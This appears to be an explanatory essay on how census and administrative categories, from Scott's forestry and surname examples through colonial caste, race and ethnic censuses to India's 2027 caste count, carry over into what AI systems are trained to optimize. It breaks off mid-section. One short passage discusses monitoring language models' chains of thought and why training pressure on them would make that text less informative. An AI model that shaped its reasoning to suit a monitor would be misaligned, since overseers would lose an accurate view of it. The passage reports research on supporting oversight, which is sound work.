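# State Classification and AI Objectives: How Census and Administrative Categories Enter What AI Systems Optimize For

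## What it means for a state to make people legible, and what an AI objective is

State classification is the sorting of people, places, languages and work into official categories, such as nationality, ethnic group, occupation and official language. Governments use these categories to tax, police, count and serve people. The categories matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers build AI systems from data, and some of that data comes from governments or uses their categories. For instance, a program that predicts which households are poor needs a definition of a poor household, which often comes from a ministry.

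States do much of their sorting of people with censuses and administrative registers. A census counts a whole population at one moment. Enumerators ask everyone the same questions, and a statistical office publishes totals. An administrative register is a running list of named individuals (births, voters, taxpayers, pensioners) that officials consult when they decide something about one of them. The historian Simon Szreter points out that European states spread the census through their empires in the nineteenth century, but registers existed long before that in Athens, Rome, China and Japan. An official category is a class that a state defines for a census, a register, an identity document or a benefit. Both censuses and registers need such categories, since any total must count a defined class.

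### Forests and surnames

Most later writers on why states want such categories start from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott, a political scientist, wanted to understand why states so often seemed hostile to people who move around, such as nomads and runaway serfs. He concluded that officials were trying to arrange the population so that they could tax it, conscript it and prevent rebellion. He called what they wanted legibility, meaning that officials can read a population or territory from a distance because somebody has simplified it into standard records.

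His opening example is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to know how much revenue a forest would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, and Beckmann subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to find how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians then worked out the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, the *Normalbaum*, and foresters used the resulting tables to estimate the timber in forests they had barely visited.

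The foresters then changed the forest itself to match their tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted the trees in straight rows, all at the same time. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old mixed woodland had supplied. The first crop of Norway spruce took up to eighty years to mature and was a great commercial success, but it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, output fell by 20 to 30 percent, and foresters put out nest boxes to replace the hollow trees they had removed.

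Surnames are the same story with people in it. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent family name, and locally they didn't need one. As Scott later put it in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), local names work perfectly well for locals, while state names exist to guide an official "stranger". An English tax collector might face a village where nine men in ten shared six Christian names. If a man offered no second name, the clerk made one up, and the man often never heard of it. When Florence attempted a great tax census in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, a fifth in the lesser towns and a tenth in the countryside. Second names thinned out with distance from the tax office. (The census itself failed, through cost, popular resistance and uncooperative local elites.)

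The Spanish imposed permanent surnames in the Philippines in a few years, a process that had taken centuries in Europe. In 1849 Governor Narciso Clavería ordered Filipinos to take surnames from a printed catalogue. Each town received some pages of the alphabetical list, so whole towns ended up with surnames starting with the same letter. Teachers had to forbid pupils to use any other name, and officials could not accept a deed or petition without the new one. Scott reports that the change was expected to cost 20,000 pesos and raise an extra 100,000 or 200,000 pesos a year. But clerks rarely recorded people's old names, so it was very hard to trace property and tax payments from before the change. Some people escaped the renaming altogether, but by the twentieth century the vast majority of Filipinos had surnames from the catalogue and regarded them simply as their own.

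Historians of colonial censuses call this last step objectification, when people come to treat official categories, including their own, as real and bounded groups. Scott's explanation is that people organize their lives around the official record because courts, schools and police act on it.

### What the simplification leaves out

Scott breaks the making of an official fact into three operations. Officials fix a common unit (a size class of tree, a type of job), assign each case to a unit, and then add up the cases. Adding them up produces facts that nobody could have known before, such as how tuberculosis varies with income, but each of the three operations also discards information.

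Official records leave out whatever has no official use. A seventeenth-century encyclopedia listed elm as good for mill wheels, coffins, cattle feed and healing wounds, while the revenue tables recorded volume of timber. Records also omit differences within a class. A person is "gainfully employed" or is not, however odd and changeable their working life, and once officials have set the class they have to treat everyone in it as alike. Most such records are also static, so they don't show change over time. Scott compares official records to maps, which would be useless if they included everything, and he thinks the officials who compile them usually know how much the records hide.

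When people consult only the record, an error in it can count for more than a fact that was never recorded. Rahman's *Who Do They Think You Are?* describes Khetrabasi Pradhan, an eighty-year-old Indian man who died after a wrong age on his voter card had shut him out of a pension. Singh's *Seeing Like an Infrastructure*, an essay on India's biometric identity system Aadhaar, describes homeless people in Delhi who could enrol only by giving a charity's address. A man who had lived in the north of the city for twenty years might then have to vote in the south. Singh also discusses people in the residual category, "none of the above", about whom the system records only that they don't fit.

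Legibility can also help a state kill. In May 1941, under Nazi occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews, working partly from an exceptionally thorough population register. The occupiers eventually deported some 65,000 of the city's Jews. Scott comments that the same records could as easily have been used to feed them. In his account, legibility provides only the capacity for a full-scale disaster, which also requires planners with boundless faith in their designs, an authoritarian state willing to impose them, and a society too weak to resist.

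Critics accept much of this history but dispute the lesson drawn from it. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), argued that people hidden from the state are at the mercy of whoever holds power nearby. The emperor Justinian could not stop great landlords from hiring away his soldiers and using them to bully tenants, because he could not see into the estates. Szreter, in *The right of registration*, argues that England's parish registers, begun in 1538, let ordinary people prove descent and inheritance, and helped magistrates settle which parish owed relief to which pauper. Records also let citizens hold governments to account. Rahman notes that ethnic categories in the English census made it possible to see, in 2020, that people of Bangladeshi ethnicity were twice as likely to die of Covid as white Britons, while Germany, which rarely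 collects data on ethnicity, has trouble proving such gaps at all. States also often keep records badly. Apartheid South Africa sought vast numbers of files, but according to research by Szreter's colleague Keith Breckenridge, it never managed its own paperwork and had only weak control. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) counters that planners often did learn much of what they needed. DeLong also raises a fair objection to Scott's choice of examples. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), he asks why Scott opened with German forestry when English farmers about a century earlier had worked out sustainable crop rotations by systematic experiment. Scott concedes much of this in advance, calling the state "the ground of both our freedoms and our unfreedoms". These criticisms seriously weaken the idea that official categories are bad because officials made them, but they don't weaken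 the claim that officials made them.

### The other meaning of "legible"

AI researchers use "legible" in a different sense. Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people who worry about models misbehaving want to read it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call reasoning legible if a person can follow it. They had a language model grade the reasoning of five 2025 systems from 0 to 4, and the average scores, converted to percentages, ranged from about 97% to almost 100%. Confused reasoning can still get full marks if a reader can follow it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, complain that earlier papers define legibility inconsistently, and they instead measure whether a weaker model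 can finish the task from part of the reasoning.

In this usage, a person or a monitoring program reads a machine, whereas in Scott's an official reads a population. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) applies Scott's idea to AI and makes the same distinction, focusing on what institutions can read with the help of AI rather than what people can read inside a model. Both senses raise a worry about changing what is read to suit the reader. OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on its models' chains of thought so that the text stays informative, whereas some foresters planted trees to suit their tables.

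### What an AI objective is

An AI objective is whatever people train, tune or select a system to score well on. As used here, the term does not imply that the system wants anything.

Suppose a town council wants an app that takes a photo of a piece of rubbish and names the right bin (paper, plastic, food or general waste). The *model* is a program with many adjustable numbers that takes in a photo and outputs a bin. An *example* is one of the photos that the developers use to set those numbers. Its *label* is the answer attached to it, here the bin that a worker at the sorting plant wrote down. The *loss* is a score for how badly the model's answers match the labels, and training repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to reduce the loss.

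The council may add a *constraint*, a condition that the model has to meet while keeping the loss low. A fairness constraint requires similar errors or decisions across named groups, for example that the app be wrong about equally often in every district. Finally, the council tests several companies' apps on a thousand photos it has kept back and buys the one that scores best. Those photos are a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks used to score, compare and choose models. The loss, constraint and benchmark together make up the objective.

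This council puts plastic-lined paper coffee cups in general waste because the local plant can't separate the layers, while the next town puts them in paper. Neither is mistaken about cups, and the model will learn whichever answer the labels give. The council probably cares about how much usable paper it collects. The recorded bin is a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for that goal. If the plant buys a better machine and the council moves cups to paper, the app will keep sending them to general waste until somebody relabels the photos and retrains the model. Even then, the corrected app will score lower on a benchmark that uses the old answers. Lock-in is this persistence of a category after the reason for it has gone or the authorities have changed it.

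Large language models have objectives in the same sense, though the labels are less visible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways of setting them. Developers can collect people's preferences between answers, use these to train a second model that scores responses, and train the language model to score well. Or, where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics or code, they can reward correct answers directly. Roytburg and colleagues observe that developers optimize the reasoning of current models largely for the correctness of the final answer, and this objective still depends on someone having decided which answer is correct.

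Plenty of government software has no objective of this kind. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) gives the American benefits platforms ACCESS in Florida, TIERS in Texas and CalWIN in California as examples of hand-coded systems, in which programmers write each eligibility rule. Each category in such a system appears in a rule that someone can find and edit. When a program derives its rules from data instead, the *Typology* describes those rules as deeply entangled with the data.

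### The argument in five premises

Put Scott's account of official categories next to this account of objectives, and an argument suggests itself.

1. Official categories are choices, and the officials who made them could have chosen otherwise.
2. National datasets carry these categories into the material from which developers build AI.
3. AI objectives that developers define on that material inherit the categories.
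4. The categories are hard to remove once they are there.
5. So revision authority, meaning the legal or practical power to add, merge, split or remove a category, is power over what AI optimizes for.

Scott's evidence is strong mostly for the claim that categories are choices, though some categories leave more room for choice than others. Clavería could have filled his catalogue with any words he liked. A forester can choose where one size class ends and the next begins, but not how thick the trees are. The clearest evidence of choice comes from cases where two states, or one state at two dates, sort the same people differently.

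How much official data reaches AI is an empirical question, and the answer must vary a lot by application. A spam filter, for example, does not depend on census data. Even when a dataset includes an official category, the objective may not inherit it. If nobody uses the category as a label, a constraint or part of a benchmark, the system is not optimized to reproduce it, though it may still learn from it.

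Entanglement of the sort that the *Typology* describes makes categories expensive to remove, but not impossible. The council in the example could relabel its photos in a month if it cared to. Categories that persist only because nobody has paid to change them would not survive a determined ministry with a budget.

Even so, the state may not hold all the power. A statistical office may split an ethnic category in two while developers keep using the old list or borrow another country's. Developers then hold much of the practical power, whatever the law provides. Officials who revise a category may also not have AI in mind, and so influence systems they have never heard of. People whom a category misdescribes may struggle to be heard. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of public participation in government AI, finds that agencies' documentation procedures select the community input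 that fits their existing categories and filter out the input that would most constrain them. It is based on a close reading of published governance documents in three cases, so it is evidence about how agencies handle objections but not about what any model then does.

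## How colonial censuses turned loose identities into fixed categories

Filipinos came to regard the surnames in Clavería's catalogue as their own, but nobody decided that all the families under one letter formed a people. Colonial censuses went further, because officials used them to sort people into groups. Historians still disagree about how far those groups existed before the sorting. This matters for the argument's first premise, that official categories are choices, because officials had little to choose if they only recorded groups that everyone already recognized.

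Objectification is the idea that people come to treat official categories as real groups. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn applied it to India in "The Census, Social Structure and Objectification in South Asia". *Politics of Representation* (2021), a thesis on caste and the census, dates scholars' interest in the caste census from the essay's publication in 1987. Cohn argued that an enumerator's question makes people step back and say what they are. On his account, educated Indians in the nineteenth century were already learning to see their own culture as something they could describe, compare and defend. Census officials took that exercise to almost every household.

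### From list to petition

The British completed their first census of India in 1872, but they did not count every province at the same time. From 1881 they held a census every ten years, and the 1931 census was the last with full caste tables.

Officials first needed a list of castes. A caste is a hereditary group whose members mostly marry one another, but the English word covers both *jati* and *varna*. A jati is a birth group, and there are thousands of them, many confined to one region. A varna is one of four ranks in Sanskrit texts: Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers and artisans), with the so-called untouchables below all four. When enumerators asked for a caste, people might give a jati, but also a clan, a sect, a trade or a title. To make the list, officials had to decide which answers were castes and which were different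 names for the same caste.

Clerks then assigned each person to an entry, and the entries kept changing. The Punjab census report of 1911 includes a glossary of caste synonyms. To follow the province's castes from 1881 to 1921, the economist Guilhem Cassan had to track hundreds of changes of name and classification (*Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, 2013).

In "Census, Map, Museum", a chapter added to *Imagined Communities* in 1991, the political scientist Benedict Anderson wrote that the fiction of the census is that everyone has exactly one place in it, with no fractions. He describes a man accused of murder in Cirebon, on Java, in the late seventeenth century. The local court recorded him by his title and rank, as a high official, while the Dutch East India Company's records listed him as Chinese. Anderson sees no reason to suppose the man thought of himself as Chinese.

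Governments then published the totals. Anderson noted that earlier rulers in Southeast Asia had also counted their subjects, but mainly those they could tax or conscript, while colonial officials counted women and children too. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai thinks the totals themselves did much to fix people's identities. In "Number in the Colonial Imagination" (1993), he contrasts Britain, where officials organized the census mostly by place and occupation, with India, where they relied heavily on caste and religion. A villager knew the Muslims or the weavers of the district, but with a printed total could think of every Muslim in the province as one group of a known size, and so as a majority or a minority. Appadurai doubts that officials needed most of these figures to govern, and thinks they often used them to win arguments with one another.

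Census figures mattered more once seats and jobs depended on them. In 1909 the government gave Muslims separate electorates for the legislative councils. In Madras in 1916, a group of politicians published the Non-Brahmin Manifesto, which compared the Brahmins' share of the population, about 3 percent, with their far larger share of university degrees and government posts. That comparison required counts by caste.

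When something depends on a category, people ask officials to reclassify them. H. H. Risley, the civil servant who directed the 1901 census, believed that caste rested on race and had spent years measuring noses to show it. He told his provincial superintendents to rank the castes by social precedence, according to local opinion. The Khatris, a trading caste from Punjab, learned that officials meant to class them as Vaishyas. They held a conference at Bareilly and protested, and Risley accepted them as Kshatriyas. Officials had dropped the order of precedence by the 1911 census, but the superintendent for Bengal, L. S. S. O'Malley, still received petitions weighing one and a half maunds (about 56 kilograms) from castes that wanted new names or higher positions. He blamed the 1901 ranking, which he called "a legacy of trouble", and reported a general belief in Bengal that the census was meant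 to fix each caste's rank.

Petitions on that scale are good evidence that caste leaders took the census seriously, but weaker evidence about everyone else, since literate men who wanted posts and seats ran many of the caste associations. Those leaders also did not simply accept what officials told them. *Politics of Representation* describes how non-Brahmin politicians in Bombay, and then the Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar (Dalits are the people whom others called untouchable), used the statistics for their own purposes. It is hard to tell from the outside whether someone treats a category as real because a clerk wrote it down or because the government will hear complaints only under that category.

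### Counting by caste before the British

The historian Nicholas Dirks made the most ambitious version of the argument in *Castes of Mind* (2001). He argues that Indians had belonged to many kinds of group at once, such as lineages, temple communities, sects, trading associations and the followings of local kings, and that caste was one tie among these. Under British rule, he says, it became the single term that could express all of them, though he doesn't claim that the British invented it. The rebellion of 1857 surprised officials and made them badly want to understand Indian society, and the census was one way they tried to.

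Some Indian rulers sorted people by caste before the British did, which complicates the claim that colonial censuses turned loose identities into fixed categories. Peabody (2002), in *Cents, Sense, Census*, examines a count of households by caste that the kingdom of Marwar, in western Rajasthan, took in its main towns between 1658 and 1664, two centuries before the first British census of India. Munhata Nainsi, the kingdom's "home minister", directed the count and included the results in a large survey of its districts. Peabody also traces links between lists like Nainsi's and the first colonial counts, so early British officials were partly building on Indian records. Guha (2003), in *The Politics of Identity and Enumeration in India c. 1600–1990*, questions the broader idea that identities were vague until modern governments began to count them. He finds that long before colonial rule,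 Indian states recorded communities, and communities were well aware of who belonged to them.

These critics are right that the British were not the first to count people by community, which weakens Anderson's and Appadurai's arguments to the extent that they rely on the practice being new. But Nainsi counted households in the towns of one kingdom, for its administrators. The British tried to count every individual across the subcontinent, under headings that clerks had to reconcile between provinces. They also printed the results for anyone to dispute, whereas an official in Marwar in 1660 could record a townsman's caste, but the townsman had no published rank to petition against.

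Dirks's claim that caste absorbed other ties is harder to test, because a list of castes can't show how much caste mattered compared with ties to a sect or a patron. L. Middleton, a superintendent of the 1921 census in Punjab, held a similar view. He blamed the government's "passion for labels and pigeon-holes" for hardening a system that he thought had been very fluid under Indian rule. But he had not seen Punjab under Indian rule, which ended when the British annexed it in 1849.

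### A price on caste in Punjab

None of this measures how many people moved from one category to another. The best numbers come from Cassan, who studied a law that made membership in certain castes valuable. In late nineteenth-century Punjab, indebted landowners were losing their fields to moneylenders from the towns. This alarmed the government, because the Indian army recruited heavily from the landowning castes. Under the Punjab Alienation of Land Act, which took effect in June 1901, officials drew up a list of "agricultural" castes for each district. Members of the listed castes could sell or mortgage land only to each other. Since they held almost all the land, almost nobody else could buy any. From 1902 the government also used the list to choose who received land in the canal colonies, where new irrigation was turning six million acres of desert into rich farmland.

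Officials complained in their 1904–05 report of "menials that have acquired money" who were trying to get themselves recorded as agricultural. A few years later they described whole tribes applying for a different designation. Other people made purchases in a listed neighbour's name or lobbied to have their own caste added to the list.

Cassan looked for the effect in the censuses of 1881 to 1921. After merging renamed and reclassified entries he could follow 86 caste groups, which together covered at least 97.7 percent of the people in the districts and states he tracked. He couldn't simply compare the sizes of the listed and unlisted castes, because they had been growing at different rates before the law. So he asked whether the *difference* in growth changed after 1901. For each caste and each decade he estimated an equation of this form:

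growth = a + b × (agricultural) + c × (after 1901) + d × (agricultural and after 1901)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't, so d is the change in the growth gap between the two groups. For British Punjab as a whole, d was about 0.08, or 8 percentage points per decade. Before the law, the agricultural castes grew about 2 points a decade more slowly than the others, and afterwards they grew about 6 points faster.

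Factors other than people changing their answers could explain that number. Plague, malaria and influenza killed millions in these decades and might have hit the unlisted castes harder. Cassan therefore made a comparison with the Princely States, the parts of Punjab under local rulers, where the law did not apply but the epidemics presumably did. The gap did not move the same way there, and measured against those states the effect of the law was larger, at 10 to 13 points. Migration might also have changed the caste mix. Cassan recalculated assuming, as an extreme case, that every later immigrant belonged to an agricultural caste and every emigrant to a non-agricultural one, and the effect was smaller but remained. Better living conditions for landowners would have left more surviving children or more old people in the agricultural castes. In 1911 those castes had slightly fewer children,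 and their small surplus of older people explained only about a fifth of a percentage point of the growth in their share.

The coefficient d counts each switcher twice, once for leaving a caste and once for joining another. After correcting for this, Cassan estimates that 656,177 people had switched by 1921, or 7.5 percent of the non-agricultural castes. Switching was up to three times as common in districts whose residents could get canal land. He also estimates, much more tentatively, that switchers obtained 4 to 8 percent of the land the government gave out.

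These estimates are careful, but they rest on only two decades of growth before the law and two after it. It's less clear whether they show a change in identity, because the data record what people told enumerators, which may not be what they believed. Cassan calls the switching "manipulation" for this reason. The census office had no connection with the land office, so lying to an enumerator did not help anyone get land, and he concludes that the true number of switchers was, if anything, higher. Some people probably didn't know the offices were separate, however. The superintendent of the 1931 census thought that people were claiming a higher caste partly to escape the land law. More than nine in ten of those with a reason to switch had not done so after twenty years, so either the boundary was hard to cross or most people did not want to cross it.

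### The looping effect

Punjab is a fairly clean example of what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) describes classified people as moving targets, because investigating them changes them, and the definition that scientists and officials started with no longer quite fits. He contrasts them with quarks, which don't change in response to being classified. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) breaks the looping effect into two phases. People change their behavior in response to a classification, and then the classifiers revise it to keep up.

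Hacking wrote a lot about medicine and psychiatry, but Lambert notes in *Hacking and Human Kinds* that his examples often come from governments. Nineteenth-century officials obsessively sorted suicides by motive, and Hacking thought this helped create features of the act that people now take for granted, such as the suicide note.

In Punjab, people claimed membership of listed castes, which is Laimann's first phase. Officials then lengthened the list and wrote instructions for catching false claims, which is the second. Cassan leaves open whether the people themselves changed. Some of the castes that petitioned after 1901 fit Hacking's description better. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas described how castes seeking a higher position gave up meat or alcohol, or began wearing the sacred thread of the upper castes, so by the next census they were living differently.

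Looping and objectification can have opposite effects on a category. A Khatri who protests that Khatris are Kshatriyas takes the ranks seriously and reinforces them. A leatherworker who claims a farming caste to get a field treats the category as just an entry on a form, and if enough people do the same, the category no longer identifies the people it was meant for.

### Rwanda and Malaya

Belgium took Rwanda from Germany during the First World War and governed it through chiefs from the Tutsi minority, whom many Belgian officials considered a superior race. In the early 1930s the Belgians registered the population and issued identity cards that stated whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Alison Des Forges's *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999) reports that people declared their own group, about 84 percent of them as Hutu, 15 percent as Tutsi and 1 percent as Twa. This contradicts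 a popular story that officials counted anyone with ten cows as Tutsi. Before registration, a family that gained or lost cattle and influence could pass over time from one group to another. The cards made this much harder, and children took their father's group.

As in India, the distinction predated the colonial records. The historian Jan Vansina argues in *Antecedents to Modern Rwanda* (2004) that it had already sharpened in the late nineteenth century, when the royal court imposed forced labour on Hutu farmers but not on Tutsi herders. The Belgians added a written record that each person carried. After independence, Hutu politicians kept the cards and used them to limit Tutsi access to schools and jobs. During the 1994 genocide, militiamen at roadblocks asked for the cards and killed people whose cards identified them as Tutsi. In the villages, killers often didn't need the cards because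 they knew their neighbours. The cards mattered most where people were strangers, which is where Scott would expect an official record to matter.

In Malaya, officials chose the categories more openly. The sociologist Charles Hirschman traced the colony's census headings in *The Meaning and Measurement of Ethnicity in Malaysia* (1987). The 1871 census of the Straits Settlements (Singapore, Penang and Malacca) had a long, unstructured list that included Bugis, Javanese, Parsees, Armenians and Malays. Within twenty years officials had grouped most of these under a few broad headings, including "Malays and other natives of the Archipelago" and "Tamils and other natives of India". They later replaced the term "nationality" with "race". C. A. Vlieland, who ran the 1931 census, admitted that by race he meant "a judicious blend, for practical ends" of origin, allegiance and social sympathies.

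Colonial census categories remained in use after independence. Malaysia's constitution defines Malays partly by conduct, as people who habitually speak Malay, follow Malay custom, profess Islam and have local roots. A family of Javanese Muslims can therefore become Malay, while a Chinese family that has lived there for two centuries usually does not. *Colonial construction of Malayness* (2006), a working paper on how the category arose, finds that the present categories of Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples), Chinese, Indian and Others each hide a great deal of variety. Malaysia's government ties university places and business ownership to Bumiputera status. Singapore kept almost the same categories (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Others) and uses them to assign second languages in schools and to cap each group's share of the flats in a public housing block.

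Neighbouring Myanmar kept its colonial list with fewer changes. For the 2014 census, the government used a list of 135 "national races" and allowed each person only one. The Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy organization, traces this list through two military-led governments to a flawed British census of 1931. The Rohingya are not on it. Kolås (2025) explains in *Rohingya identity, nationhood and the census* that the government denies they exist as a people and calls them Bengalis, and that ethnicity helps decide who can be a citizen.

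### Does counting lead to conflict?

Rwanda and Myanmar suggest that official categories make violence more likely, but those cases could have been picked to fit the claim. The political scientists Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh tried to test it across the world. Lieberman and Singh (2012) had argued that writing ethnic differences into state institutions raises tension, even when the state means to accommodate minorities or has no particular strategy. *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict* (Lieberman and Singh, 2017) classified more than a thousand census questionnaires from over 150 countries by whether they asked about race, ethnicity, tribe, religion, language or caste, and compared the results with three separate datasets on ethnic violence after the Second World War.

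Countries that counted people this way had more violence on all three measures. Between 1946 and 2005, their odds of a new ethnic war were roughly two to three times as high, after allowing for income, population, colonial history, political instability and several other factors. New ethnic wars began in only 1.6 percent of the country-years in the data. If a country that didn't count people this way had a 1 in 100 chance of a new ethnic war in a given year, a similar country that did would have a 2 or 3 in 100 chance. The results held when the researchers removed any single country or region.

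Causation may run the other way, with states counting ethnic groups because those groups are already at odds. Lieberman and Singh reply that almost every African country was ethnically diverse in the late nineteenth century, yet in several of them ethnicity plays no part in politics today. They also added seven measures of ethnic diversity and exclusion to their models, one at a time, and the link with violence stayed significant at the 90 percent level or better. This helps, but diversity isn't the same as hostility, which is what might lead a government to start counting. Comparing a country with itself before and after it began to count would be more convincing. They did this for a related outcome, the number of ethnic groups that matter in national politics. The estimated effect was close to zero unless they left out Russia, the Soviet Union and China, which they regard as extreme outliers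 because no other country has more than twenty such groups.

Lange, Jeong and Amasyali (2021), in *The colonial origins of ethnic warfare*, got a different answer by separating the census from other policies. They studied former British and French colonies from 1946 to 2010, which had 63 outbreaks of ethnic civil war. For each colony they recorded how many kinds of community its censuses had counted, on a scale from 0 to 5, and whether the colonial legislature had given some communities special seats or electorates. The census score had no general relationship with war, but special representation did, especially soon after independence. *Communalizing Colonial Policies and Postcolonial Ethnic Warfare* (2021), a companion study of the British Empire with Myanmar as its detailed case, similarly found that census categories had limited or mixed effects, while favouring some communities in the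 legislature and the security forces raised the odds of war.

The two sets of results don't flatly contradict each other, since Lieberman and Singh look at most of the world and at whether a country counts people by group at all. The colonial studies have trouble separating the effects of these policies, because colonies with one tended to have the others. I'd still put more weight on the colonial result for the narrow question of whether a list is enough by itself.

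### What the officials could choose

Officials in these cases clearly had choices, and some of them said so. Risley chose to rank castes in 1901, and his successors chose not to. Vlieland used a blended definition of race to suit practical ends. The Punjab government listed agricultural castes district by district, so a caste could be on the list in one district and not in another. Officials also chose to record one caste or one race for each person, although they could have recorded several overlapping ties.

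Officials had much less choice about which differences people noticed. Lieberman and Singh, who think state institutions matter a great deal, concede that states can't count categories "out of thin air". Nainsi's households had castes before any British official asked, and Hutu farmers knew who exempted whom from forced labour. So premise 1 holds if it means officials decided which distinctions to record, where to draw the lines, and what to attach to them. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the census created the groups.

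Of these decisions, what to attach to a category seems to have mattered most. Hundreds of thousands of Punjabis changed their census answers within twenty years because access to land depended on them, and special legislative seats predict war, while census headings do not. Attaching benefits to a category also limits what later officials can do. Once land, schooling or a seat in the legislature depends on a category, some people will defend it and others will try to get into it, whatever statisticians think of it. India's governments stopped counting most castes after independence, yet they used the 1931 census to identify further "backward" classes when extending benefits to them.

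## How census answers become categories, from India's 1931 count to 2027

India's governments have tried once, in 2011, to replace the caste figures of 1931. Officials asked households across the country for their caste and received about 4.6 million different names, which no government has turned into a published table. The 2027 census, now under way, includes a similar caste question.

A statistical office turns answers into a table using a coding frame, which is a list of categories and the rules for assigning answers to them. The rules can matter as much as the list. India reserves legislative seats, government jobs and university places for the Scheduled Castes (SCs), most of them castes that others once treated as untouchable. Chandramouli (2026), in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census*, points out that only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can have SC status. Two neighbours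 who give the same caste name can therefore be placed in different categories if one is Hindu and the other Christian. There is no such religious restriction for the Scheduled Tribes (STs), who are mostly indigenous communities, or the Other Backward Classes (OBCs), a large and loosely defined set of disadvantaged communities with their own quotas.

### Three ways to code an answer

Suppose a man tells an enumerator that his caste is Modi. With a closed list, the possible answers are set in advance, and he has to fit one of them or go under "other". With an open question that the office codes later, the enumerator types "Modi", and months afterwards a clerk or a computer program assigns it to a category. An enumerator can also match the answer to a list during the interview, by looking through the entries for that state, asking a question or two if several could fit, and tapping one.

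Matching ought to give the cleanest data, since the respondent is still there to explain what he meant. But it usually stores only the code, so if the enumerator taps the wrong entry, nobody can discover the mistake later. Coding afterwards preserves the respondent's own word, so another office could sort the same answers differently ten years later, though it could no longer ask him what he meant.

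India uses closed lists for SCs and STs. Chopra and Henry, in *HOW TO COUNT GENERAL CATEGORY CASTES OBCS*, count 1,170 castes and 890 tribes on these lists, which Parliament amends from time to time. Two states have recently matched everyone's caste to a list. According to NDTV's *Census Asks 40 Questions. Why Number 10 Is A Battleground*, enumerators in Bihar's 2023 caste survey listened to the answer and entered one of 215 codes, 214 for castes and one for anybody else. In Telangana in 2024, enumerators first established a person's broad social group and then chose from the castes listed under it. There were 242 castes in all, plus entries for "others" and for people who did not want to state a caste. Both states got usable totals, and Bihar reported that backward classes of all kinds made up just over 63 percent of its people.

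Someone still has to write the list of codes. Jitan Ram Manjhi, a Bihar politician who is now a minister in the national government, complained to the state assembly that the survey had given two codes to Bhuiyan and Musahar, which he said were one community. He said a single code would have shown 5.4 million people, and so a bigger claim on welfare. If he was right, the split came from the list written before the survey began, not from a mistake by enumerators.

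### The 52 percent estimate

The British collected caste data once more, in 1941, but the Second World War disrupted the tabulation and the government never released the figures. The first census of independent India, in 1951, counted only SCs and STs separately. Leaders including Jawaharlal Nehru reportedly thought a full caste count would divide a country that needed unity. But governments still wanted to help other disadvantaged communities, which would eventually raise the question of how many people belonged to them.

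In 1980 the question was before a commission led by B. P. Mandal. Mandal asked for a caste census, but the government refused. According to NDTV, the commission instead started with the whole population and subtracted the 16.16 percent in non-Hindu communities, the 22.56 percent who were SC or ST, and the 17.58 percent in "forward" Hindu castes. It had to use the 1931 census for the forward castes.

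100 − 16.16 − 22.56 − 17.58 = 43.70

Backward Hindus were therefore 43.7 percent of the population, or about 52 percent if non-Hindu communities are excluded. The commission assumed that a similar proportion of non-Hindus were backward, which added roughly 8.4 points and brought the national figure to 52 percent.

Nobody had counted OBCs at any stage. The commission decided who was forward and treated whoever remained as OBC. The calculation also holds only if the forward castes grew at the same rate as everyone else for half a century. If their share in 1980 had been two points higher than the calculation gave, the OBC share would have come out just under 50 percent.

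The 52 percent estimate had limited effect on the size of the quota. The Supreme Court had capped reservations at 50 percent, and SCs and STs already had 22.5 percent, so the commission recommended 27 percent and would presumably have done the same if its estimate had been 45 percent. People still cite the 52 percent figure. Some later surveys have produced somewhat lower estimates, but no official figure has replaced it.

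### Why 2011 produced 4.6 million castes

The Socio-Economic and Caste Census (SECC) of 2011, run outside the main census, was supposed to provide a proper count of castes. Respondents could state their caste however they liked, and The Wire reports nearly 4.67 million distinct caste names, compared with 4,147 castes in 1931.

The 1931 figure of roughly four thousand castes is what remained after census staff had merged names, while the 2011 figure of roughly four million counts the names people gave. *Will counting caste help to reduce inequality?* gives both kinds of figure for the same population in an older example. In 1881 the inhabitants of Madras presidency, a province of British India, returned 3,208 castes, which officials regrouped into 309. The question was about the same each time, so most of the difference between the low and high figures comes from the coding frame or the lack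 of one.

Chandramouli, who headed the census office as Registrar General in 2011, blames self-declaration without a settled list of castes. The entries included spelling variants, surnames, clans, sects and occupations. According to NDTV's summary of a 2021 affidavit, the social justice ministry told the Supreme Court that people had used clan names, sub-caste names, titles and synonyms interchangeably, and that in several hundred cases the caste column held a number or a symbol. The government released the SECC's economic data but never its caste data.

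Outsiders have never seen the raw caste file, so the claim that it is useless rests on the word of governments that might have had political reasons to withhold it. Governments led by both of the main national parties did so, which weakens that suspicion. Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician of India, told Ranjan (2026), in *Census 2027*, that the country has over 4 million castes and sub-castes, but that figure counts each spelling as a separate group.

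### Balija, Kapu and Modi

J. K. Bajaj gave several examples of this problem in an interview with Nair (2026), *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*. He was a member of the Rohini Commission, which the government appointed to divide the OBCs into sub-categories.

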